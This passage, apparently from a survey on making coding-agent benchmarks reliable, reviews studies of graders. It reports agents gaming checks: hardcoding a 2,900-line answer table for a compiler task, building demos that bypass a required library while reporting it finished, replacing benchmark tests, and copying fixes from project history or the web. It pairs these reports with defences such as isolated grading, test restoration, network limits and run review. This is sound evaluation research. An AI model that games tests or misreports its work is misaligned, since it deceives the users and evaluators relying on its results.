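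But a correct patch can fail a developers' test. In Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym, 55 percent of the tasks they judged had a test that rejected correct fixes, often because it required behaviour that the problem report didn't mention. Such tests may explain some of the gap in the table, although PHP's documented behaviour shows that the range() patch was wrong.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on other crashing inputs and compared the patched program's behaviour with that of a reference repair. The top three of its 11 agents stopped the original crash in over 97 percent of tasks. With several related crashing inputs, their pass rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent. When the grader also checked that the program still handled harmless inputs properly, the rates fell to about half. Across all the agents, testing only the original crash inflated success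 by a factor of 1.83 on average.

One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, one part of mruby should pack them into a list for another part to read. Because of a wrong threshold, the packing sometimes didn't happen, and the second part crashed. The developers corrected the threshold. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported failure, but other routines could still fail the same way. Worse, if the first argument was a list, the program treated it as the full set of arguments and silently gave a wrong result.

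Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose correct fix is outside the functions named in the crash report. Patching such bugs where the crash occurs is especially likely to be wrong, so the factor of 1.83 is probably too high for security bugs in general. The corresponding factor for Opus 4.7 on Le and colleagues' bugs is about 1.5.

### How 179 verdicts went wrong

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, compared two sets of security tests on the same programs, which lets readers see why each set erred. Agents had added features to existing projects, and the tests checked whether the new code was open to attack. The projects' maintainers wrote one set, and a language model generated the other by working out the possible attacks and writing tests for their effects.

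The two sets gave the same verdict on 2,271 of 2,450 working programs. They disagreed on the other 179, which meant that one set was wrong each time. The researchers ran an attack on each of these programs and checked the result by hand.

| Wrong verdict | Maintainers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vulnerable program | 30 | 25 |
| … because the test tried only one input or path | 23 | 11 |
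| Rejected a secure program | 106 | 18 |
| … because the test demanded a detail of the original fix | 68 | 4 |

The other 14 false acceptances by the generated tests came from checks that never observed the vulnerable behaviour. Most of these checks replaced part of the program with a mock, a simplified stand-in, so the weak code did not run in a way that could expose the vulnerability. Adding more inputs would not fix these tests, as it would a test that tries only one input.

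Both sets seem to catch over 98 percent of the vulnerable programs, but this figure is probably too high. Wang and colleagues assumed the verdict was correct whenever the sets agreed, so a vulnerable program that both missed counted as secure.

### Working toward visible checks

Most of the agents discussed so far could not see the checks. Agents that can see them have a more precise target than the instructions, but it may be the wrong target. For each of 62 bugs in the Go language, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the crashing input, a short program that showed which function failed. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent.

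In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran an experiment on access to the checks. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to take a data table written for React, a toolkit for building web pages, and rebuild it for another toolkit, Angular. The instructions required a library of reusable parts and ruled out a single all-in-one demo. The original table was available as a working program, so it was clear how the parts should behave.

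The grader had 222 tests that clicked and typed in a browser. The tests couldn't click on a library by itself, so they ran on a demo application that was supposed to use it. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them and see the names of those that failed, but it couldn't see any test code. In one of those two conditions, the prompt warned that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made three runs per condition.

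| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221 to 222 | 5 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. All 11 runs in which the agent ran the tests ended with 221 or 222 passes. In seven of them, however, the demo contained its own code for functions such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version was unused or missing. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with access and Claude in two. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and reported that the work was complete.

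To confirm that the library code was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it and ran the tests again. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose demo did use its library.

The prompts differed slightly in other ways, and three runs per model and condition are too few for precise rates. But the requirement to build a library was identical in every prompt, and only agents that used the tests bypassed it. Access to the tests also did some good. Agents without it built real libraries but stopped with 33 to 74 behaviours missing, after relying on their own simpler tests.

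The grader could have caught the bypassed libraries by supplying its own demo. The researchers did write one for each of the six runs without access, because those agents had not built any.

*SpecBench* measures the same tendency with two sets of tests for each task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 large programming jobs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. In a database task, for example, visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

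Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests but did much worse on held-out tests, especially on large jobs. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size is only a loose guide to the gap, with an R² of 0.21. Weaker models had larger gaps, although their visible scores almost matched those of stronger models.

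In the most extreme case, an agent was meant to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its program recognised the test programs and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software that selected between attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

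### Fitting the tests and intending to deceive

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means getting a score without doing the task it is meant to measure. That seems too broad, because combined features are harder to build than separate ones, and an agent that honestly attempts the whole job can also do worse on the held-out tests. When the researchers made some combined tests visible, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks, where the agent may have been unable to make the features work together.

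Their own inspection of the programs supports this. Deliberate exploits such as the answer table were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately, without the shared structure needed to make them work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The same thing happens to human programmers who work through a list of failing tests.

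Ma and colleagues don't call their result cheating either. Their tests described the right behaviour, the agents could not read the test code, and a correct library would have passed. Still, some agents reported finishing parts of the library that the demo never used or that did not exist. Such a report misleads the user, whether deliberately or because the model lost track of what it had built.

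The score can't show whether the agent made an honest mistake or played a deliberate trick, because both can leave the same final state. The record of the run is better evidence. An agent that replaces report.py with a line that prints "9,400" may have misread the task as a request for this month's total. If it first notes that the grader only uses one file, and then tells the user that the program now handles repeated orders, the case for deception is much stronger. The agent hasn't interfered with the grader in either case, and the grader should fail the program in both.

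### Stronger tests and what they reject

The obvious fix is to add tests, and sometimes this has no downside. Suppose an agent fixes the sales report with a program that stores only the last 200 order numbers. The program passes on all three of the grader's files because none has more than 200 rows, but it counts some repeated orders twice in a longer file. A hidden test using a 1,000-row file, with the same order in the first and last rows, would catch this error without rejecting any correct program.

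Zhang and colleagues tried to add tests on a larger scale by turning their counterexamples into tests for SWE-Gym. A new test had to pass on the original code and the reference solution, and fail on the wrong patch it came from. The task also needed at least one other accepted patch that they had not counted as a false acceptance, and the test had to pass on all such patches. This last condition protects correct patches that differ from the reference. They then ran the tests on patches from later training runs and kept a test only if both models had labelled as incorrect every patch that it rejected.

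This left 493 tests on 143 tasks, and these tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrongly accepted patches. The other 81 tasks with wrongly accepted patches got no new tests, mostly because they had no other acceptable patch to check a test against. In one task from pydantic, a Python library for validating data, the filters discarded four of five new tests, and the remaining one caught only one of five wrong patches.

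The new tests were less effective on patches that were not used to create them. In a random sample of later patches, they caught about a quarter of the false acceptances. This low figure is partly because just over half of the false acceptances were on tasks without any new tests. On tasks with new tests, the tests caught about half. The filters seemed to protect correct work from rejection, since both models judged 96.1 percent of the rejected later patches incorrect.

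Tests can accept less wrong work without rejecting more correct work. In AuraForge, the generated tests accepted slightly fewer vulnerable programs than the maintainers' tests did, and they rejected 2.8 percent of secure programs, while the maintainers' tests rejected 16.7 percent. The main reason is probably that 87 percent of the generated sets tested that an attack had no effect, compared with 48 percent of the maintainers' sets. For example, a secure program can show an unauthorised visitor an error message or send the visitor to the login page. A test for the attack's effect accepts either response, but a test for a particular error message rejects the program that uses the login page.

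Rejecting fewer correct programs also makes a pass more trustworthy. Of the 2,450 programs, 635 were secure. The maintainers' tests passed 529 of these and 30 vulnerable ones, so 5.4 percent of their passes were wrong. The generated tests passed 617 secure programs and 25 vulnerable ones, an error rate of 3.9 percent among passes.

Comparing with a reference solution is riskier. PatchBench requires the patched program to produce the same results as the reference repair on harmless inputs. This catches damage that a crash test misses, but it could also reject a program whose different results are equally acceptable. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking any difference against the requirements before calling the patch wrong.

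Writing the tests from the requirements helps. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had a model write tests for small Python functions. When the model received a list of the rules the function had to follow, its tests caught all 30 faulty programs in one experiment and never rejected a correct one. Tests written from only the short original request, with advice to test unusual inputs, rejected 33 percent of the correct programs because the model guessed some of the expected results wrongly. Doubling the number of such tests hardly helped.

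Another model wrote the programs in that experiment, and they were faulty because they broke rules it had not seen. Using unseen rules is reasonable for finding bugs, but a grader that did the same would fail agents for not meeting requirements nobody had given them. If a builder wants to test a rule, the agent has to be able to find it in the instructions or the workspace.

For instance, the builder of the sales-report task might add a file in which order 701 appears first at 20 dollars and later at 25. A program that skips repeated order numbers counts 20 dollars, and one that keeps the latest amount for each number counts 25. Both are correct on files like the original, where every order costs the same, and the instructions don't specify which amount should count. The builder would have to add that rule to the instructions before using this file.

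## Keeping answers and grading code out of the agent's reach

Unlike a model that can only send back text, an agent in a workspace can run programs, sometimes on the same machine used to grade its work. If that machine also holds the tests, the correct answers or the software that records the score, the agent may be able to read or change them. It can then pass even well-written checks without doing the work.

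Known cases have four main causes:

- The grader runs in the agent's environment, so the agent can alter the tests or the results they report.
- The answer is somewhere in the workspace, such as in a leftover file or in the project's history.
- The solution is on the open internet, and the agent has a connection.
- The solution was in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

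Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by replacing the benchmark's tests, without completing any task. Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley audited ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any task (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026).

The Berkeley team used a program designed to look for such flaws, so its result shows what is possible on the benchmarks rather than what ordinary agents do. But models do copy answers. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

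### Grading on a separate machine

The basic protection is to grade the work on a machine the agent has never touched. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, the agent works in its own container. When it stops, the harness extracts the agent's changes to the code, applies them to a fresh container, and runs the tests there. Altered settings, cached files and anything else the agent left behind can't affect the result. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, also use a separate container, and grade only the work the agent has committed to the project's version history.

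The second container adds little overhead, but this method doesn't suit every task. Unlike a code change, a configured server or a running database is hard to move to another machine. Terminal-Bench 2, for example, graded its command-line tasks in place. For such tasks, the builder can at least keep the tests off the machine until the agent has stopped and have the grader inspect the system from outside.

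Even after the work is moved, the grader has to execute the agent's code, which may be unsafe. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which explains how Artificial Analysis ranks coding agents, describes a fix in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Tasks that run the agent's code during grading now run it in a separate process, as a user with restricted rights.

For the sales report, the protected procedure could look like this:

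```
after the agent stops:
    save the workspace and the record of the run           # 1
    if the saved orders.csv != ORIGINAL: return 0          # 2

    for each test file and its correct total:
        start a clean machine that holds no totals         # 3
        copy in report.py and the test file, nothing else  # 4
        run report.py with restricted rights               # 5
        compare its output with the total, elsewhere       # 6
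```

Line 2 is necessary because the clean machine gets its own order file, so a grader that checked only that file would miss an agent that had deleted rows from the original. Line 4 has a drawback. An agent that sensibly moved the counting into a second Python file would fail, because that file isn't copied to the clean machine. The builder should either copy all the Python files or tell the agent to keep the whole repair in report.py.

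### Restoring the official tests

Software projects usually keep their tests next to the code, so an agent can edit both. *BeyondSWE* therefore restores all test files after applying the agent's changes. Restoring only the official test files is not enough, because other files can also affect how tests run. Wang and colleagues found this gap in SWE-bench. It is safer to start from a clean copy of the project and add only the source files the agent was allowed to change.

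Restoring the tests throws away any useful tests the agent wrote, which matters if the task asked for them. It also erases evidence of tampering. Suppose two agents make the same correct repair, but one also weakens a test to hide another failure. After the harness restores the tests, both agents get the same passing score. A company using the second agent would want to know about the edit, because it would have no harness to undo it.

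The harness can keep this evidence by saving a list of the changed test files before restoring them. *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding agent, has its reviewers judge such edits by whether the harness will overwrite the file. If it will, the edit can't affect the score, though it may show what the agent intended. If it won't, the edit can change the score and is much more serious.

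*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately adds a folder with the solution and the tests to each agent's machine, along with a note that the agent shouldn't explore it. Monitoring software clearly records whether the agent explores the folder anyway, but an agent that finds some other shortcut counts as honest.

### Removing the project's history

Most software projects use git, a program that stores past versions of the code. To turn an old fix into a task, a benchmark builder sets the project back to its state before the fix, but the stored history may still contain the later versions, including the fix. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, had this problem. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that an audit by the company Datacurve had found Claude models reading the official fixes there.

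Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index in mid-June after finding that some models copied solutions from project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE has different tasks, so the change in scores doesn't show how much copying had affected the earlier results.

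To measure that, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues ran the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks with and without the later history (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). The agents had no internet access, and the project files were identical in both conditions.

| Model | Tasks solved, later history present | Tasks solved, later history removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
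| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Scores for ten of the 13 commercial models tested changed by about a point or less. Because the effect was so uneven, it distorted the ranking. Opus 4.6 ranked third among the 13 with the later history and eighth without it.

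GPT-5.4 displayed the exact official fix in successful runs on 5.3 percent of the tasks but lost only 3.3 points when the later history was removed, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks by itself. A model with a small loss may still be able to use the leak. Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.8 percent of the tasks when the prompt told it to consult the history before editing, compared with 49.7 percent when the later history was removed.

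*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison with eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages. No model scored higher after the cleanup. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, which is only six tasks and could be due to chance. The leak had remained because the existing cleanup worked for Python projects but skipped the other languages.

Builders disagree about how much version history to remove. *BeyondSWE* deletes only what came after the starting point, as does the research group Epoch AI, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Le and colleagues remove everything and leave a single saved version. That is simpler to get right, but it takes away history that programmers use, since looking at recent changes is often the easiest way to understand a new fault.

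Keeping the earlier history requires more care. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of coding agents, deletes the later versions from the disk, checks that none remain, and cancels the run if any do. An audit of 386 run records still found five leaks. In each, the agent had opened an old version that involved the same files as the official fix. These versions belonged to the project's earlier history, so removing them would have changed the task.

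### Limiting the network

Removing the project history achieves little if the agent can find the same fix online. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by the code editor company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The audit put online look-ups of the fix at 57 percent and use of the project history at 9 percent.

The safest option is to cut the agent's internet connection, as Epoch AI does. Everything the agent might need must then be on the machine beforehand, so Cuadron and Gupta package each project with fixed versions of the software it depends on. The agent also loses information a person would have. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars agents from fetching web pages and acknowledges that some problem reports contain links or images they can't open as a result.

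Another option is to block only the sites most likely to hold the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that blocks GitHub, where the projects are published, and hides the project history. The agent can still use the rest of the web, where it may find the same code. The center warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

In three repairs on two benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used was not enough, because the same information was available another way. They therefore replay the recorded shortcut to confirm that it no longer works, then let agents attempt the task afresh and review any new passes by the original standard. They also run the reference solution to check that the task can still be completed. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information, and every pass was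 legitimate.

Network connections inside the test setup need limits too. In some CVE-Bench tasks, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it, so agents could pass by contacting the server directly. When Zhu and colleagues closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10 percent.

When a task needs internet access, the builder can keep its solution private. In the Artificial Analysis index, agents working on FrontierCode have internet access, but the tasks are not public. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. If a solution becomes public, the builder may have to drop the task, as Terminal-Bench did with two tasks in version 4.0.

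### Reading the record of passing runs

Terminal-Bench's tasks are public and its agents can go online, so its maintainers rely heavily on reviewing runs afterwards. Under the benchmark's 2026 integrity rules, submitters must include the full record of every passing run. A language model judge checks these records for reward hacking, and a run that found its solution online, for example, scores zero. Submitters can contest the verdict. The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so that people can check their runs before submitting them.

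Artificial Analysis applies the same policy, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The judge sees the agent's commands and their results, together with the task, its tests and its reference solution. It bases its decision on what the agent obtained rather than which sites the agent visited. Reading a library's documentation is acceptable, and so is an unsuccessful search for the solution if the agent then does the work itself. Copying the expected output is unacceptable even if the agent also did some real work.

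Deciding whether an agent cheated by reading project history takes more judgement than checking for banned commands. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* disables the commands that display this history where it can, and otherwise counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This rule is easy to apply, but it also fails an agent that only looked at old versions to understand a bug. *FrogNano* warns that confusing past versions with the future fix is the most common source of false accusations.

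Luo and colleagues used language models to review 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed that the agent deliberately chose to use a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. A second model challenged each verdict, and a different model settled disagreements. This process changed 7.9 percent of the verdicts.

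To check the automated verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of these. The comparison left out the eight runs on which they disagreed, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the verdicts are in difficult cases.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers calculated the share of passed tasks that had at least one passing run with a violation. This share rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, and from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the network and the project history differed between setups, so these are not controlled comparisons.

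When a benchmark leaves answers within the agent's reach, a model that stops copying them can score lower than one that copies. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. Reviewing the runs corrects this, but it requires a capable model to read every passing run.

### Solutions the model already knows

Running the agent on a clean machine with no network does not stop it from using a solution the model learned in training. Reviewers may also miss this, because the agent can write a remembered fix without looking anything up.

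OpenAI tested for such memories in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns of questioning to draw task-specific information out of a model. Another model judged how much of it each reply contained. GPT-5 had the official fix and might have revealed parts of it, so a further judge checked the cases that looked most serious.

GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task when given a short piece of its description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third task, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

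OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so the results don't show which family is the most contaminated. They also don't show how often a model uses what it memorized when nobody is questioning it. But the material was clearly in the training data of all three.

Other evidence suggests that what a model remembers from training affects its scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web toolkit Django, the tests required a new option called edit_only, which the instructions didn't clearly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

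Such memories help most when the instructions leave out something the tests require, which OpenAI found in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. Let s be the probability that an agent passes without having seen the solution, and r the probability that it remembers enough of the solution to pass. If the two are independent, contamination raises its chance of passing by

r(1 − s)

If r is 0.3, memory adds 3 percentage points on a clear task that the agent would otherwise pass 90 percent of the time. It adds more than 29 points on a task where the agent has to guess an unstated name and would otherwise pass only 2 percent of the time.

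Suppose the sales-report grader called a function named unique_total that the instructions never mentioned. A skilled agent would repair the report but fail because it wouldn't know to use that name. An agent that had seen the published solution could use the name and pass, so the task would mainly test whether the model had seen the task before.

Nobody can delete a solution from a trained model like a file, so solutions have to be protected before training. OpenAI recommends writing original tasks and keeping them private. For public tasks, it suggests password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let AI developers find benchmark files and filter them out of their training data. A canary string only works if developers filter for it. Private tasks are more reliable, but OpenAI acknowledges that having experts write tasks and reviewers grade the results takes a lot of resources.

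Newer tasks also help for a while. In OpenAI's tests, contamination was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But its project history contained solutions, so a benchmark with little contamination can still leak its answers.

### The model, the harness developer and the benchmark

When an agent gets a score it hasn't earned, the fault may lie with the model, the people who built its harness, or the benchmark. Terminal-Bench calls the first case reward hacking, where the model exploits a loophole during the run. It calls the second cheating, where the submitter changes the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. The agent forfeits a run for reward hacking, but the whole submission is taken down for cheating.

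The published cases of cheating range from apparent misunderstandings to deliberate deception. The company OpenBlock changed the time limits for its agent OB-1, then said it hadn't known that this was forbidden. It was also found to have stored encrypted solutions inside OB-1, and apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot received each task's tests during setup, which the company called an accident. Even if it was accidental, this would have given Pilot an unfair advantage, so the maintainers removed the result and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

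The line between cheating by developers and reward hacking by an agent is not always clear. An agent called ForgeCode starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The developers had designed the instruction file, but the agent had apparently added the solution on its own. The maintainers list this as cheating but applied their penalty for reward hacking, which is to set only the affected runs to zero.

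In other cases, the benchmark is to blame. Le and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a Go program for cleaning up web pages. The bug report suggested that an earlier fix had stopped working, so the agent looked for that fix in the project's history, as a programmer would have. The researchers had left the history in place for this test. The run is poor evidence that the agent can work out the repair, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty, as it could be if the agent had opened a folder after reading a note telling it not to.

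If the benchmark is at fault, penalising a single run or submitter doesn't solve the problem, because every other agent had the same opportunity. The builder has to repair the benchmark and update all the scores. Under Terminal-Bench's rule, the maintainers can regrade the saved results if only the grader changed, but they have to run all the agents again if the tasks or the agent's environment changed. Removing project history would count as a change to the environment.

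## Testing the grader before using it

A builder can find many of these faults before anyone relies on a score by running the grader on work whose correct verdict is known. The runs that take the least effort should come first, because a grader that fails the reference solution needs fixing before its other verdicts mean much.

| Run the grader on | Expected verdict | What a different verdict would reveal |
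|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | pass | A broken environment, a wrong expected value or an impossible task |
| The workspace of an agent that did nothing | fail | A target that the starting state already meets |
| Deliberately broken solutions | fail | Behaviour that no check covers |
| Correct solutions written in other ways | pass | A check tied to one way of doing the task |
| All of the above, several times | the same every time | An unstable test, or leftovers from an earlier run |
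| A random sample of agents' work that people have also judged | the same as the people's | Mistakes that the builder didn't think of |

La, Jo and colleagues (2026) published results for most of these steps in *GameEngineBench*. They removed 110 features from nine existing projects for Unreal Engine 5, a program for building and running video games, then described each missing feature and asked agents to put it back. Once an agent stops, the grader adds hidden tests to its work and runs the game. In 71 tasks, it also connects more copies of the game to simulate other players joining. Eleven combinations of model and harness attempted every task, producing 1,210 submissions. The best combination completed 46.4 percent of the tasks.

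### The reference solution and the idle agent

La and colleagues graded all 110 reference solutions twice, and all 220 runs passed, excluding two failed attempts at one test that is sensitive to how busy the machine is. Both passed when repeated on an idle machine.

A reference run is especially useful after a change to the grader's environment. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested SWE-Bench Pro's grader without network access. They counted a task as usable only if the reference solution passed three times and an empty change failed three times. Of 120 tasks, 113 met this condition. For one of the other seven, the grader needed software packages that it couldn't download offline. The reference solution passed when the packages were available but failed every offline run, as any agent's solution would have.

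When the grader rejects the idle agent's workspace, the builder should also check why. La and colleagues required each starting project to compile and then fail on the behaviour they had removed. In the sales report, the untouched program should fail because it prints 10,000. If it fails because the grader can't find orders.csv, the run doesn't show whether the checks can detect repeated orders.

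### Broken solutions

A mutant is a deliberately broken copy of a program. La and colleagues made mutants from the reference solutions of 72 tasks, putting a single fault in each, and kept only those that a review confirmed were wrong. The grader rejected 550 of the remaining 567, or 97.0 percent.

The surviving mutants are worth reading one by one. In 13 of the 17, the tests ran the faulty code but didn't check anything that the fault changed. Three had faults in code that no test reached, and one could be caught only in a situation that the tests couldn't reliably produce. In one mutant, a timer that should repeatedly add computer-controlled players fired only once, so only the first wave arrived. The test checked that the timer was running when the match began but didn't wait for a second wave.

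Mutants also show which tests are worth running. The grader rejected 65 of the 67 mutants that broke the coordination between the server and the players' copies of the game. It caught 51 of those 65 only because some tests check the game from a connected player's side. Among real submissions, 64 passed every test confined to a single copy of the game and failed only when the grader checked another player's copy.

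The 97 percent is probably too high for faults in general. La and colleagues used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests, and 38 of the tasks had no mutants. Each mutant also has one small fault, while an agent may misunderstand a whole feature.

For the sales report, one useful mutant would compare only the last three digits of each order number. It would pass the current tests because both hidden files use only three-digit order numbers. In a longer file, it would treat orders 701 and 1701 as the same and leave one out. Adding those two orders to a hidden file would catch the mutant without rejecting any correct program.

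### Correct solutions written in other ways

A grader could reject every mutant by accepting only exact copies of the reference solution, so the builder also needs to test it on correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured both errors on a large scale. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 software tasks, written by 23 models. Twelve agent configurations then wrote tests from the problem reports, and the researchers ran those tests on all the patches. These are three of the configurations:

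| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best of the twelve at rejecting wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. Someone who measured only how often the tests rejected wrong patches would have chosen them. The last column also requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met this requirement on 59.29 percent of the tasks, but most of the test sets that met it still misjudged at least one other patch.

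In a case from Caddy, a web server, one set of tests made both errors. According to the problem report, the server failed to start when a setting called default_bind listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the reference. But they didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the report nor the official tests require, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

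The report doesn't mention the order of the addresses either, so the official tests may be at fault there. Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but some of the measured errors could still be errors in the labels. They also dropped tasks that were easy for most configurations, so the percentages are lower than they would be for software work in general.

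Correct patches for the same bug can differ widely. A bug in Redis, a database, passed a number to a command in scientific notation when the command needed plain digits. One correct patch changed how a script formats numbers, and another changed a condition in a separate number-conversion library. Both pass a test that stores a number and reads it back, but a test that checks for a call to a particular function may reject one of them.

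Even tests that check only behaviour can reject a good solution if the grader has only the software packages the reference solution used. Ding and colleagues built graders like this for 11 tasks where they thought missing packages were likely to matter. The reference solution passed on all 11, but six of 15 other accepted patches failed every run. All six passed once the grader had the packages they needed. Because the researchers selected tasks where the fault was likely, the 40 percent failure rate is not an estimate of how often it happens in general. In the sales report, the same fault would appear if an agent used the pandas library and the clean grading machine didn't have it.

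The builder can collect alternative solutions from earlier agent runs. Runs that the grader passed can reveal a fault in a new version of the grader, but they don't include correct work that the current version rejects. Some alternatives therefore have to come from people, or from failed runs that people have judged correct.

To guard against unfair rejections, La and colleagues linked 1,032 of the 1,114 hidden tests to requirements in the instructions, rather than building a separate collection of alternative solutions. Of the 821 submissions that ran and failed a test, 819 failed at least one test linked to a named requirement. A reader can easily examine such a rejection by comparing the requirement, the test and the agent's code. The rejection may still be unfair, because a test can demand more than the requirement it is linked to.

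### Repeated runs

The builder has to grade the same saved workspace again to look for unstable tests. Running the agent again would produce a different workspace, so a changed verdict could come from the agent's work rather than an unstable test. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) explains that reading the tests is not enough because their code often lacks the information needed to identify unstable ones, since the cause can be in the machine that runs them.

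A few repeats find only the worst cases. If a test wrongly fails on a share f of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a test fails by accident on 10 percent of runs, three runs will reveal the problem 27 percent of the time and twenty runs will reveal it 88 percent of the time. Rarer failures still matter when a task requires every test to pass. Ten tests that each fail by accident on 1 percent of runs would together reject about 10 percent of correct work.

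La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, and every verdict matched the original. Ten of 11,307 individual test results changed, but none of these changes affected a verdict. Their tests wait for an event up to a time limit instead of expecting it at an exact moment, which probably helped keep the results consistent.

Rebuilding the environment tests a grader more severely than repeating a run in the old one. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 evaluations from an earlier experiment and decided each by a majority of three runs. When they rebuilt the stored environments, 16 verdicts (0.83 percent) changed. That is too few to matter for most comparisons, but it could change the order of two agents whose scores are less than a point apart.

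The grader shouldn't count a result that stays unstable as a pass or a failure. Lu and colleagues rerun such cases and record any that remain inconsistent as unresolved. The builder can then repair the test or remove the task.

### A random sample of verdicts

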